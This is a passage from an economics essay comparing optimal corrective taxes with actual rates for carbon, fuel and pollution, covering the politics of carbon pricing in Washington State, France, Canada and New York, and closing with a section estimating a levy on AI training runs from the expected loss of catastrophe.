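Using the revenue from a corrective tax to cut income tax helps, but the corrective tax also raises prices, so an hour's pay buys less and people have less reason to work. In Bovenberg and de Mooij's model, this tax-interaction effect outweighs the benefit of the income tax cut, because people can partly avoid a tax on one good by switching to others. As *Environmental and Distortionary Taxes in Perspective* (Jaeger 2001) summarizes the result, the best tax generally stays below the harm even if all the revenue goes to cutting other taxes.

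Barrage (2020), in *Optimal Dynamic Carbon Taxes in a Climate–Economy Model with Distortionary Fiscal Policy*, estimated that the best carbon taxes are 8 to 24 percent lower than they would be if governments could raise money without discouraging work or investment. The simple rule's 20 percent falls inside that range.

De Mooij later argued, with Jacobs, against making this deduction. They point out that the earlier models assume everyone is identical. A government could then charge everyone the same fixed sum, which nobody could reduce by working less. Real governments tax income because people differ in what they can earn, and governments want the better paid to contribute more. Under the best possible income tax, the harm from discouraging work equals the benefit of greater equality. Raising one more dollar then costs society one dollar, so μ is 1 and the corrective tax should equal the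 harm it corrects.

Few people would claim that any country has the best possible income tax. μ is above 1 if a government redistributes more than its own values justify, and below 1 if it redistributes less, in which case the best corrective tax is higher than the harm. The argument still removes the presumption that μ must be well above 1. *Optimal Fiscal Policy in a Climate-Economy Model with Heterogeneous Households* finds that with unequal households the best US carbon tax equals the marginal damage on average, though inequality lowers that damage by 4 percent.

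The revenue could also replace a tax that does more harm than average. Fried, Novan and Peterman (2019) modeled the American economy and found that the best use of carbon revenue was to cut taxes on capital and make taxes on work more progressive. This produced higher welfare and more equality than sending every household the same check. But a government could cut capital taxes with other revenue, so the gain counts in favor of a carbon tax only if the cut wouldn't happen without it.

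For gasoline, the adjustment may raise the tax rather than lower it. Jacobs and de Mooij cite evidence that people use more gasoline when they have more leisure, so a gasoline tax makes time off slightly less attractive. In their estimates for 2000, described earlier, Parry and Small added 18 cents a gallon to the 83 cents of harm to account for the American fuel tax's interactions with taxes on work. A deduction of 20 percent is therefore near the most that existing taxes could justify for carbon, and may be in the wrong direction for gasoline.

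### Rules that act as hidden prices

If a regulator makes a power plant cut its emissions until removing the last ton costs $50, the plant cuts as much as it would under a tax of $50 a ton, so the rule has an implicit price of $50 a ton. But the plant pays nothing for the tons it still emits, so its electricity stays cheaper than it would be under the tax, and its customers have less reason to save power.

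Fuel-economy standards have the same limitation. They put a hidden price on selling inefficient cars but none on driving, and they make each mile cheaper. A strict standard can even raise the optimal fuel tax. If a standard already fixes how efficient cars are, all of the fuel saved by a tax comes from less driving, instead of Parry and Small's 40 percent. In their formula, the American harm then rises from 83 cents to $1.98 a gallon, in 2000 prices. American standards now have little force because Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero in 2025.

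Fuel taxes are easier to count. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025) adds them to carbon taxes and permit prices, net of exemptions. The table shows the results for 71 countries in 2023.

| | Share of emissions covered | Average rate per ton, where it applies | Average over all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel taxes | 24% | €55 | €13 |
| Emission permits | 22% | €20 | €4 |
| Carbon taxes | 5% | €15 | €1 |

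The total is about €18 ($20) a ton. That is more than three times the average from carbon prices alone, but only about 8 percent of the central damage estimate of $260. The United States is about three quarters of the way down the OECD's ranking of countries, between South Africa and Uruguay, according to Conversable Economist's *Effective Taxes on Carbon* (2026).

*Measuring Total Carbon Pricing* (Agnolucci, Fischer and colleagues, 2023), a World Bank study, makes a similar calculation for 142 countries and also subtracts fuel subsidies. It estimates the net tax on each fuel by subtracting the cost of supply, value-added tax and any carbon price from the retail price. In 2021, these net fuel taxes made up 87 percent of the world's total carbon price. That total price was not much higher than in 1994. In the five years to 2021, richer countries that import fuel charged an average of $42 a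 ton, while poorer countries that export it paid a net subsidy of $25 a ton.

Neither measure includes regulations such as fuel-economy standards. Agnolucci and colleagues also leave out support for renewable energy, because such support doesn't charge polluters. They warn that dividing a policy's cost by the tons of emissions it avoids makes a wasteful policy look ambitious.

Both totals also treat fuel taxes entirely as carbon prices, although those taxes have to cover congestion, crashes and local pollution too.

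### What pollution offsets cost

If regulation made up for low taxes, firms would already be making every cut in pollution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, tested this using a provision of the US Clean Air Act. Where the air fails federal standards, a company that wants to build or expand a large plant must buy offsets, paying an existing plant in the area to cut the same pollutant permanently.

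The price of an offset is a good guide to the cost of cutting the last ton of pollution, because a company that can clean up its own plant for less than that price will do so and buy fewer offsets, while an existing plant that can cut pollution for less can do so and sell the offset. Offsets are permanent but damage estimates cover a single year, so Shapiro and Walker converted offset prices into the cost of cutting one ton for one year.

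They compared offset prices from 2010 to 2019 with the benefits of cleaner air, mostly avoided deaths. Offsetting a ton of nitrogen oxides cost $1,100 to $4,300, while removing it brought benefits of $42,000 to $50,000. The ranges depend on whether the averages give more weight to places with more pollution or more people. The benefit was 12 to 37 times the price for nitrogen oxides, and 9 to 29 times for volatile organic compounds, the other main ingredient of smog. On these figures, regulation gave firms about as much reason to cut pollution further as a tax at 3 to 11 percent of the harm would.

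This contradicts a guess by Wallace Oates, who helped develop the idea of taxing pollution to reach a target. In 1997 he thought the standards for several pollutants, such as ozone, were probably much stricter than was efficient.

Shapiro and Walker argue that counting the cost of other environmental rules wouldn't close the gap, because those rules don't change a firm's choice at the margin. The firm can still spend a little more on cleaning up and a little less on offsets. Lowering the value placed on each avoided death wouldn't close the gap either. The value of a statistical life would have to fall from the $8.8 million they used to $0.5 million for the regulation of nitrogen oxides to be strict enough.

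The main weakness of the evidence is that many of these markets have few trades and prices can vary widely within a year. But in the six largest markets with records of individual trades, even prices near the top of the range were below the benefit in most years.

Only one of the 40 markets they list, Houston's market for volatile organic compound offsets, had prices above the benefit of removing a ton of pollution. The average price there was about twice the benefit. Offsets cost less than $1,000 a ton until 2010, then rose to more than $10,000 as cheap gas from fracking drew new petrochemical plants to the city. Regulation can therefore become too strict, but in Houston this happened because demand for offsets grew, not because officials in Texas wanted cleaner air than officials elsewhere.

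Across all the markets, offset prices have risen 5 to 8 percent a year on top of inflation. If they kept rising at that rate and the benefits stayed the same, a tenfold gap would close in 30 to 47 years.

### Sellers who already restrict output

James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that the usual rule for a corrective tax assumes competition. A monopolist raises its profits by selling less at a higher price, so it may already produce less of a harmful good than is best for society.

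In the first section's example, demand is P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 40 to make and does 20 of harm. Competing firms sell 60 units, but the best output is 40. A monopolist maximizes its profit by selling only 30, at a price of 70. Output is then already too low, and the welfare loss is 50. A tax of 20, equal to the harm, would cut output to 20 units and raise the loss to 200. Subsidizing the polluter by 20 a unit would instead raise output to the best level of 40.

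The general rule is to subtract the seller's markup from the harm:

t = e − m

Here m is the gap between what the seller receives and what the last unit costs to make, measured at the best output. In the example m is 40, so t = 20 − 40 = −20.

The argument matters most where a few firms dominate a market. Filling stations compete closely, and their customers can see the prices from the road. Even if stations and refiners together kept 30 cents a gallon above their costs, which is probably an overestimate, the deduction would be less than a tenth of the harm from a gallon of gasoline in the United States. No single markup applies to carbon dioxide, because the emitters range from competing manufacturers to regulated utilities.

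### Users who do different amounts of harm

In 1973 Peter Diamond worked out the best single tax rate when some users do more harm than others. His rule, already applied to binge drinkers, weights each user's harm by how much that user cuts back when the price rises.

Suppose drivers burn half of all gasoline in heavy traffic, where each gallon causes $2 of congestion, and half on empty roads, where it causes none. If a price rise makes drivers in traffic use 3 percent less fuel and other drivers 5 percent less, the best tax for congestion is 75 cents a gallon, a quarter below the average harm of $1. Parry and Small already reduced their congestion figures because commuters respond less to fuel prices, so a further deduction would count the effect twice. Carbon dioxide needs no such adjustment, since every ton does the same damage.

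### Damage at home and abroad

The largest possible deduction comes from ignoring harm to foreigners. The first Trump administration did this, which cut the damage estimate by about five sixths. In 2010 the Obama administration's working group had put the American share of the damage at 7 to 23 percent. The low end came from a climate model, and the high end was the country's share of world output. At $260 a ton for total damage, that range comes to $18 to $60, and the one sixth left after the Trump administration's cut comes to $43.

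A legislature has a serious argument for counting only domestic damage, because it answers to its own residents, who would pay the whole tax and receive only part of the benefit. But if every country does this, they all end up worse off. Suppose the world had six equal countries, each suffering a sixth of the damage. If each counted only its own share, all six would charge a sixth of the harm, which under the straight-line formula would remove only 31 percent of the avoidable loss. All six would gain from agreeing to charge the full amount.

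The domestic figure is therefore right only for a country that cares solely about its own residents and can't influence what other countries charge. The United States fits the second condition poorly, because other governments watch what large emitters do before setting their own prices.

This argument also can't explain the low offset prices that Shapiro and Walker found. Nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds mostly harm people in the region where they are emitted, so legislators who counted only American lives would still have wanted much stricter rules.

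### The remaining gap in the United States

We can now combine these adjustments. Deductions that reduce the best tax can't simply be added together. Ignoring foreign damage removes 83 percent of the harm from carbon dioxide, and existing taxes may justify a deduction of 20 percent. Adding the two would give 103 percent, which implies a subsidy for emissions. The 20 percent applies only to what is left after the first deduction, so the best tax is 13 percent of the global harm. A markup also has to come off before the division:

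t = (e − m) / μ

For carbon, the starting price is what American emitters pay in state permit markets. These markets cover roughly 7 percent of the country's emissions at about $30 a ton, which averages $2 a ton over all emissions. Other federal and state rules also impose an implicit price, but its size is unknown. The table uses an assumed $25 for every ton, which is probably too high now that EPA has repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

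| US carbon dioxide, per ton | Best price | Price charged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $260 | $2 | 0.01 |
| Existing taxes, with μ at 1.25 | $208 | $2 | 0.01 |
| Hidden price of $25 from other rules | $208 | $27 | 0.13 |
| Only damage inside the United States | $35 | $27 | 0.78 |

The adjustments before the last row reduce the shortfall from $258 to $181, so about 70 percent of it remains. Ignoring foreign damage removes most of the rest, but only because of the assumed $25. Without that $25, the final ratio would be 0.06. The final ratio also depends on the American share of the damage. If the $25 is included, the ratio is 0.56 for a share of 23 percent and 1.9 for a share of 7 percent.

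Counting fuel taxes as carbon prices would add about $14 a ton to the average carbon price across all American emissions. The ratio would then be 0.20 using global damage and 1.2 using only domestic damage. But then none of the fuel tax could be counted as a charge on drivers for congestion, crashes or local pollution.

The fuel calculation instead compares the whole tax with all of the harm. It uses Parry and Small's estimates of congestion, crash and local pollution costs in the United States, which are doubled to $1.54 a gallon to account for inflation. Climate damage at $260 a ton adds $2.26. A tax of 50 cents a gallon is typical of a state in the middle of the range.

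| US gasoline, per gallon | Best tax | Tax charged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $3.80 | $0.50 | 0.13 |
| Existing taxes, with μ at 1.25 | $3.04 | $0.50 | 0.16 |
| Markup of 30 cents | $2.80 | $0.50 | 0.18 |
| Only damage inside the United States | $1.30 | $0.50 | 0.39 |

Here too, about 70 percent of the shortfall remains before the last row. More remains if Parry and Small were right that interactions with taxes on work raise the best fuel tax. Their upward adjustment and the 20 percent deduction are rival estimates of the same effect, so only one can apply. Both tables include the climate damage from gasoline, so the two shortfalls can't be added together.

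Ignoring foreign damage lowers the corrective tax on fuel less than the one on carbon, because congestion, crashes and local pollution mostly harm Americans. A government that counted only harm to its own residents, and accepted every deduction in the table, would still want a fuel tax about two and a half times the typical one. In the states with the highest fuel taxes, drivers pay about 78 cents a gallon, which is still only 60% of the tax that government would want.

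## Why legislatures set rates below the estimates

Sound policy can't explain the whole shortfall, and politics probably explains at least part of the rest. Drivers notice a fuel tax whenever they fill the tank. Its benefit is a small reduction in harm to each of millions of people, few of whom will connect it with the tax. Companies that would pay a corrective tax can afford lobbyists to fight it. Many of the people harmed live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote. Voters may also distrust the government with the money, and legislators may not believe the estimates.

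All of these explanations could be partly true. But they make different predictions, and several governments have run something close to a test.

### What households say they will pay

Jenkins (2014) argued that voters' willingness to pay limits the carbon price to well below the harm that emissions cause. He gathered American surveys on how much people would pay to limit climate change, and polls from the 2009–2010 congressional debate over a national permit market. In his summary of the paper, the Breakthrough Institute's *Real-World Barriers to Carbon Pricing*, he reports that respondents would pay $80 to $200 per household a year.

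The average American household emits about 34 tons of carbon dioxide a year, with state averages from 25 to 48 tons. Dividing the amounts people would pay by these emissions gives a ceiling of $2 to $8 a ton, while estimates of the harm at the time ranged from about $15 to $150 a ton.

Americans already pay far more than the surveys' ceiling through fuel taxes. A tax of 50 cents a gallon works out at about $57 per ton of carbon dioxide. The ceiling looks realistic only beside the price in state permit markets, which averages about $2 a ton across all American emissions. The surveys seem to measure what people would agree to pay for the climate, which is less than they accept when the money funds roads.

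Jenkins also counts the whole tax as money lost to the household, although a government can give it back. Suppose a tax of $50 a ton cuts the average household's emissions by a tenth, or 3.4 tons, to 30.6 tons. The household pays $1,530. If it gets the same sum back as a check, it loses only the value of the driving and heating it gave up, which is 3.4 × $50 ÷ 2, or $85. On the same assumptions, a household willing to lose $80 to $200 a year could accept a tax of $49 to $77 a ton. Even $77 is far below the central damage estimate of $260, but it is almost ten times the top of Jenkins's range. Voters will accept the higher rate only if they believe the check will come and will cover what they pay.

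### Victims who can't vote

Jenkins gives another reason for low carbon prices. Today's voters in rich countries would pay most of the cost of cutting emissions, while later generations, largely in poorer countries, would get most of the benefit. Each country also has a reason to wait for others to act.

American legislatures also set low rates on harms to their own living voters, so distant or future victims can't be the main reason corrective taxes are low. Alcohol taxes cover about an eighth of the costs that the average drinker imposes on others, nearly all of them Americans. Pollution offsets under the Clean Air Act cost 3 to 11 percent of the value of the harm they prevent, and most of that harm would fall on people in the same region as the plant. Distant victims may explain why American emitters don't pay the full $260 a ton for the harm they cause. But emitters pay $2 a ton, while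 about $43 of the harm falls inside the United States by the first Trump administration's method.

Local smog and climate change both harm a great many people. Each loses a little, and almost none can trace the loss to a particular ton of emissions. That seems to matter more to the rates legislatures set than where or when those people live.

### Washington State's votes

Washington State held the first American referendums on a carbon tax, in 2016 and 2018, and voters rejected both proposals. The 2016 proposal would have used the revenue to cut sales and business taxes and pay rebates to low earners. Many environmental groups wanted the money spent on clean energy instead, and the 2018 proposal would have spent it that way.

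| Year | Price per ton | Use of revenue | Vote in favor of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $15, then $25 and rising | Tax cuts and rebates | 41% |
| 2018 | $15, rising by $2 a year | Clean energy and other green spending | 43% |
| 2024, on repealing a permit market | $50 to $60 in 2023, about $30 in 2024 | Transport and green spending | 62% |

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the first two votes across the state's precincts. Ideology, measured by how each precinct voted on other ballot measures, explained 90 percent of the variation. This shows why some precincts were more supportive than others, but not why the state as a whole voted no. They also found that the prospect of higher energy bills explained part of the average voter's opposition. Conservatives preferred the 2016 plan and liberals the 2018 plan, so changing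 the use of the revenue gained some supporters and lost others.

Oil companies paid for most of the roughly $31 million campaign against the 2018 proposal. That spending may have been enough to defeat it, but the 2016 proposal did slightly worse even though its opponents spent far less.

In 2021 the legislature created a permit market without holding a referendum. Permits soon cost more than either rejected tax would have, and opponents blamed the market for high gasoline prices. Yet in 2024 voters chose by a wide margin to keep it. By then, the state was spending the revenue, and defenders could name projects that repeal would cancel. It may also have helped that repeal was now the proposed change, so keeping the market required a "no" vote, the same vote that had defeated both taxes.

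*The political economy of carbon pricing* compared countries, American states and Canadian provinces over time. It found that political conditions mainly affected whether a government introduced a carbon price, and that the price then tended to stay near its initial level. Governments introduced carbon prices either by compensating carbon-heavy industries or after those industries had weakened. Organized groups that would pay a tax may therefore have the most influence when it is being introduced and they can bargain over exemptions and the opening rate.

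### What people believe about rebates

Economists often recommend returning carbon revenue as equal payments to everyone. Most poorer households gain because they spend less on fuel than richer ones, but people don't believe this.

France's carbon tax rose from €7 a ton in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018 and was due to reach €86.20 in 2022. The government abandoned the planned increases in November 2018 after the yellow vest protests, which began over fuel prices. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports a survey, conducted a few months after the government's decision, that asked more than 3,000 people about a further tax of €50 a ton. Under the proposal, gasoline would cost 11 cents more a liter and every adult would receive €110 a year.

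Household spending data suggested that 70 percent of households would gain from the plan, but only 14 percent of respondents thought theirs would. 17 percent thought the plan would reduce pollution and help the climate, and 10 percent approved of it.

People who dislike a tax may convince themselves that it will cost them money, so Douenne and Fabre needed a way to test whether that belief causes opposition or results from it. They offered versions of the tax that paid only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of people, and randomly assigned each person one of the two versions with cutoffs just above and below their income. Someone at the 35th percentile of income, for example, might see a version that paid the bottom 40 percent or one that paid only the bottom 30 percent, which excluded them. Believing that they would gain made people 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax.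 In a separate test, believing that the tax would cut emissions made them 40 points more likely to accept it.

These effects give a rough estimate of how much opposition rests on mistaken beliefs. If every household that would gain from the tax knew it, the share of people expecting to gain would rise by 56 percentage points, which would raise approval by 28 points, to 38 percent. If everyone also thought the tax would work, approval would rise by another 33 points, to about 71 percent. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the effects add up and apply equally to everyone.

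Changing those beliefs is much harder. Douenne and Fabre's information had little effect because opponents took in bad news about the tax and dismissed good news. The 10 percent is also unusually low because they ran the survey during the protests. In surveys before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax.

Existing rebates are a better test than a hypothetical one. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* summarizes a 2022 study of Canada and Switzerland by Matto Mildenberger and three other political scientists. They interviewed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after a federal carbon charge and its rebate began. Support barely moved in Ontario and ended five points higher in Saskatchewan, at 32 percent.

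Many people didn't notice the rebate, which came as a credit on their income tax return. Soon after the first payments, only 55 percent of people in Ontario knew that they had received one. People also underestimated its size, guessing an average of C$149 in Ontario, where the true average was C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, where it was C$444.

The researchers then showed half of a group of 605 Canadians a mock-up of their tax return with their true rebate on it. Seeing the rebate didn't change support for carbon pricing, but it made people more likely to think that the charge cost them more than they got back, although most households gained. The shift was mainly among Conservative voters.

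Switzerland pays its rebate as a discount on health insurance, and 85 percent of people didn't know they received it. Telling them slightly raised support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one. These results suggest that lack of awareness is only part of the problem, and that people judge a rebate largely by what they think of the party behind it.

### Canada's carbon charge

Canada put the economists' plan into practice on a large scale. A 2018 law imposed a charge on fuel in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. The government returned most of the money to households in payments based on province and household size, not fuel use.

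Canada's federal carbon charge started at C$20 a ton in 2019 and reached C$50 in 2022. In 2020 the government announced that the charge would keep rising, to C$170 in 2030. About 80 percent of households received more in rebates than they paid directly. Opponents preferred a second set of official estimates, which also counted lower wages and investment income and showed a net loss for the average household.

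In 2023, as living costs rose, the Canadian government exempted home heating oil from its carbon charge for three years. Most of the benefit went to the Atlantic provinces, and people who heated with gas asked why they still had to pay. The Conservatives, well ahead in the polls, promised to "axe the tax". By 2024 the charge was C$80 a ton (about US$57), a little over a fifth of the central damage estimate.

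Mark Carney set Canada's consumer carbon price to zero within hours of becoming prime minister in March 2025. The law let the cabinet do this by regulation, so Parliament didn't vote. The last quarterly rebates for a family of four ranged from C$220 in two Atlantic provinces to C$456 in Alberta (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025). They went out from April 22, three weeks after the charge had ended. The government then proposed to delete the charge from the law (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law*, 2025).

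Carney's Liberals won the election that April. Removing the charge may have helped them, but Trudeau's resignation and Trump's threats against Canada also changed the race, so the result is weak evidence of how many votes the charge had been losing them.

The government kept the price on industry, which voters don't see on a receipt. Large emitters pay only for emissions above a standard for their sector, which works much like a refund on output. This price was also due to reach C$170 in 2030. In May 2026 the government cut the 2030 figure to C$115, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Carbon Markets In Transition*. Mondaq's *Future Of Canada’s Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* (2026) reports that the price will be C$130 in 2035 and then rise by 1.5 percent a year to C$140 in 2040. If inflation is 2 percent a year, C$140 in 2040 will be worth C$106 in today's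 money, only C$11 more than the current price of C$95.

The new schedule came out of a deal with Alberta, Canada's main oil-producing province. Firms there can buy credits from cleaner competitors instead of paying the official price. Alberta had so many credits that they traded at about C$20 in 2025, when the official price was C$95. In December the province loosened its rules further, and credits fell as low as C$17, according to Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026). The federal government could have imposed its own system, but Environment Minister Julie Dabrusin said it wanted to avoid "fighting with our provinces". Credits recovered to about C$40 in early 2026, and Alberta has agreed to a minimum price of C$60 from 2030, though credits issued before the new rule can still sell for less.

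The table compares the prices for 2030 with that year's central damage estimate. It assumes 2 percent inflation and C$1.40 to the US dollar.

| Industrial carbon price in 2030 | Canadian dollars per ton | Tax-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Old schedule | 170 | 0.39 |
| New schedule | 115 | 0.26 |
| Minimum for Alberta credits | 60 | 0.14 |

Oil sands companies have long wanted carbon pricing scrapped, and the deal tied the carbon price to a new oil pipeline to the Pacific coast, according to CityNews' *Feds, Alberta nearing deal on $130/tonne industrial carbon price by 2040* (2026). The Canadian Climate Institute found that the whole package would do little to cut emissions, as The Canadian Press reported in *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026). Michael Bernstein, who runs the climate policy group Clean Prosperity, told The Canadian Press in an interview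 carried by Global News that the deal was weaker on paper but stronger in reality, because he doubted that the old plan would ever have worked.

The Canadian government says it still wants to strengthen the industrial carbon price, according to the Western Standard's *Carney unveils new net-zero agenda backed by billions of dollars*. In October 2026, officials from every province and territory held their first meeting on linking Canada's carbon markets (Environment and Climate Change Canada, *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group to boost cooperation*, 2026).

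Canada's experience supports two explanations. Households noticed the fuel charge, and the government abolished it even though most of them got back more than they paid. Few voters noticed the price on industry, and the companies that paid it negotiated it down.

### New York's congestion charge

New York drivers could object to an equally visible charge, but it has survived. A 2019 state law required a toll on driving into the busiest part of Manhattan to support $15 billion of investment in public transit, which meant raising about $1 billion a year. An appointed board based the daytime charge of $15 for cars on that revenue target.

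In June 2024, weeks before the launch, Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the plan because of the cost of living. After the November election she revived it at $9, the lowest charge the federal environmental review had covered. The charge is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Neither the original rate nor the reduced one came from an estimate of how much delay a car causes.

The toll began in January 2025. The transit authority counted about 11 percent fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year and raised more than $500 million. Cody Cook and other economists compared New York with other American cities and found that traffic in the zone moved about 15 percent faster in the first months. If $15 was the right charge, the straight-line formula implies that a $9 toll secures 84 percent of the benefit. The true cost of delay in Manhattan may be much higher than $15, in which case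 the share would be lower.

Opposition to New York's congestion toll weakened in polls after the launch, and a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's attempt to end it. New Yorkers could see within weeks whether the streets were clearer, whereas Canadians who paid the carbon charge for six years could never see the climate damage it prevented.

### Do rates follow the estimates?

Canada also offers the clearest test of whether a better estimate of harm leads to a higher tax. In April 2023 it adopted the estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency finalized that December. Its official figure for the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide rose from roughly C$50 to roughly C$250, but the government didn't change its carbon price schedule. Two years later it abolished the consumer charge, and a year after that it cut the industrial price.

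The original schedule hadn't followed the estimate either. In 2020 the government planned a price of C$170, more than three times its own estimate of the harm, to help meet its 2030 emissions target.

The United States had no national carbon tax when its official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide rose from $51 to $190. The closest equivalent was a charge on methane from large oil and gas facilities, which Congress passed in 2022. It started at $900 a ton and was due to reach $1,500 in 2026, close to the official estimate of methane's damage at the time. But it applied only to emissions above a threshold, and in 2025 Congress postponed it until 2034. California's carbon permits sold for nearly $39 in the month before the Environmental Protection Agency adopted the $190 estimate, and for less than $30 during much of 2025.

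Britain's case is similar. In 2021 the government more than tripled the carbon value it uses to judge its own projects, but it left its carbon tax on power stations at £18 a ton, where it had been since 2016. Britain is a weaker test than Canada because its carbon value is based on the cost of meeting climate targets rather than the damage from emissions.

None of these cases shows a tax rising because the official estimate rose. There are too few cases to prove that this never happens, but the Canadian one is hard to dismiss, because the estimate increased about fivefold and the price later fell.

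Governments do use the estimates when they write regulations and sometimes when they set subsidies, but they seem more willing to use an estimate of harm to justify paying a company than to justify charging one. In 2016, for example, New York State based its payments to nuclear power plants on the federal social cost of carbon, minus the carbon price already included in electricity prices.

Doubt about the estimates is a poor explanation for rates this low. The average carbon price across all the world's emissions is about $6 a ton, and the lowest estimate of global damage considered earlier was $64. A legislator who trusted only that older estimate would still want a price about ten times higher. Doubt probably matters more as an argument used by people who already oppose a tax.

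The need for revenue has led legislatures to change rates much more often than estimates of external costs have. Congress raised the federal cigarette tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in 2009 to pay for children's health insurance. Its last increase in the gasoline tax, in 1993, was meant to reduce the budget deficit. Sweden introduced its carbon tax as part of a reform that cut income taxes and had to replace the lost revenue. In each case, the government needed a particular sum, and a tax on fuel or tobacco was a reliable way to raise it.

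### What the highest rates have in common

A few taxes have approached or exceeded an estimate of the harm. Norway, Uruguay and Sweden have high carbon prices on the emissions they cover. Britain's fuel duty exceeded the harm around 2000, and cigarette taxes in Britain and much of the United States exceed what smokers cost strangers.

All six taxes fall on fuel or tobacco, which governments had taxed for decades before anyone estimated the external cost. Fuel and tobacco companies collect the taxes, so the government deals with a few large firms instead of millions of drivers or smokers. People keep buying most of what they bought before, so the revenue is dependable. Most of the rates rose in steps over many years, though Uruguay's relabeled gasoline tax did not.

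Exemptions for exporters are also common, but not universal. Sweden shielded much of its industry from its carbon tax, while Norway charges its offshore oil and gas producers. These producers can deduct the tax from profits that the state taxes at 78 percent, so the government in effect bears most of the cost.

An old tax base, easy collection, steady demand and a need for revenue may make a high rate possible, but they don't guarantee one. American governments have taxed gasoline for a century, they collect the tax from a small number of companies, drivers can't easily do without fuel, and the revenue pays for roads. Yet the typical tax, at 50 cents a gallon, is only about an eighth of the full harm from burning a gallon, which comes to about $3.80 with climate damage abroad included. British fuel duty lost two fifths of its real value despite having all the same features.

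Six cases are also too few for a shared feature to prove much. Suppose half of all corrective taxes have some feature that has no effect on the rate. The chance that six unrelated taxes all have it is 1 in 64, but someone who checks 20 such features has a 27 percent chance of finding at least one that all six share. Some of these six taxes are also related. Sweden and Norway introduced their carbon taxes in the same year, and the same British finance ministry set both fuel duty and tobacco duty. If the six amount to only four independent cases, the chance of finding at least one shared feature among the 20 rises above 70 percent.

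The evidence that revenue needs influence rates is stronger than this comparison suggests, because in some cases we know how officials set the rate. New York's board had to raise about $1 billion a year and calculated the toll that would do it.

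## Estimating a levy for AI catastrophic risk

A government could set a levy on AI the way New York set its toll, by working back from the money it wants to raise. A corrective levy has to start from the harm instead. For catastrophic risk, the harm from one more unit of AI development is the probability of catastrophe that the unit adds, times the loss if the catastrophe happens. The levy is that expected loss, less whatever part of it the developer already bears:

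levy = Δp × L − b

Here Δp is the added probability, L is the loss, and b is the developer's own share. The unit could be a training run, in which a developer uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a new model.

The simplest version counts only the lives of people now in the United States. There are about 340 million of them, and at $10 million each, L is $3.4 quadrillion. Before subtracting b, the levy is $3.4 billion on a training run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and $340 billion on one that adds a one-in-10,000 chance.

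The loss is more than a hundred times the country's annual output, but a levy of $3.4 billion comes to only $10 for each American. Valuing lives this way is less reliable for large risks. For a 1 percent risk, the levy would be $100,000 a person, which most people couldn't pay.

Counting only Americans makes the levy too small, as it did for carbon. If each foreign life counts in proportion to income, as in EPA's carbon estimate, including the rest of the world makes L roughly four times larger. But if the catastrophe comes ten years after the training run, L could be about a third lower, because people have fewer years left to lose and the loss is discounted.

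The developer's share of the loss is tiny. If it employs 10,000 people, they are 0.003 percent of the population. If it is worth $1 trillion, its owners stand to lose 0.03 percent of $3.4 quadrillion. Liability law adds little to that share, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it.

Developers also ignore most of what their rivals stand to lose. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several laboratories racing to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory would wipe out the future profits of all of them. With three equal laboratories, each ignores two thirds of the danger that its own speed adds for the industry. The losses to everyone outside the industry are additional.

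### What a laboratory could pay

A leading training run probably costs between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars, and the largest laboratories take in tens of billions of dollars a year. If a $1 billion run added a 1 in 3.4 million chance of catastrophe, the levy would be another $1 billion, doubling the cost of the run. If it added a 1 in 68,000 chance, the levy would be $50 billion, about a year's revenue for a large laboratory. A levy much larger than that would work as a ban, because no company would start a run that costs more than the model could earn.

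Most published estimates describe the total risk from AI over years or decades, so someone has to decide how much of it each run adds. The table divides the total equally among 100 large runs, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Total risk | Added by each run | Levy per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion |
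| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion |

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a 1 percent risk as his benchmark and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk is divided equally among runs, any of these figures implies a levy that no laboratory could pay. Even a total risk of 0.1 percent implies a levy on each run of about two thirds of a large laboratory's annual revenue.

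### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones asks instead how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. He starts from the $100,000 that an American would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which exceeds output per person of about $85,000. He also cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

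In his model, people spend part of their income on safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Spending x lowers the risk like this:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

The assumed risk without any spending, δ, is 1 percent, and the assumed share of it that spending could ever remove, φ, is half. The effectiveness of spending, α, is set so that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. With these values, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

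| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
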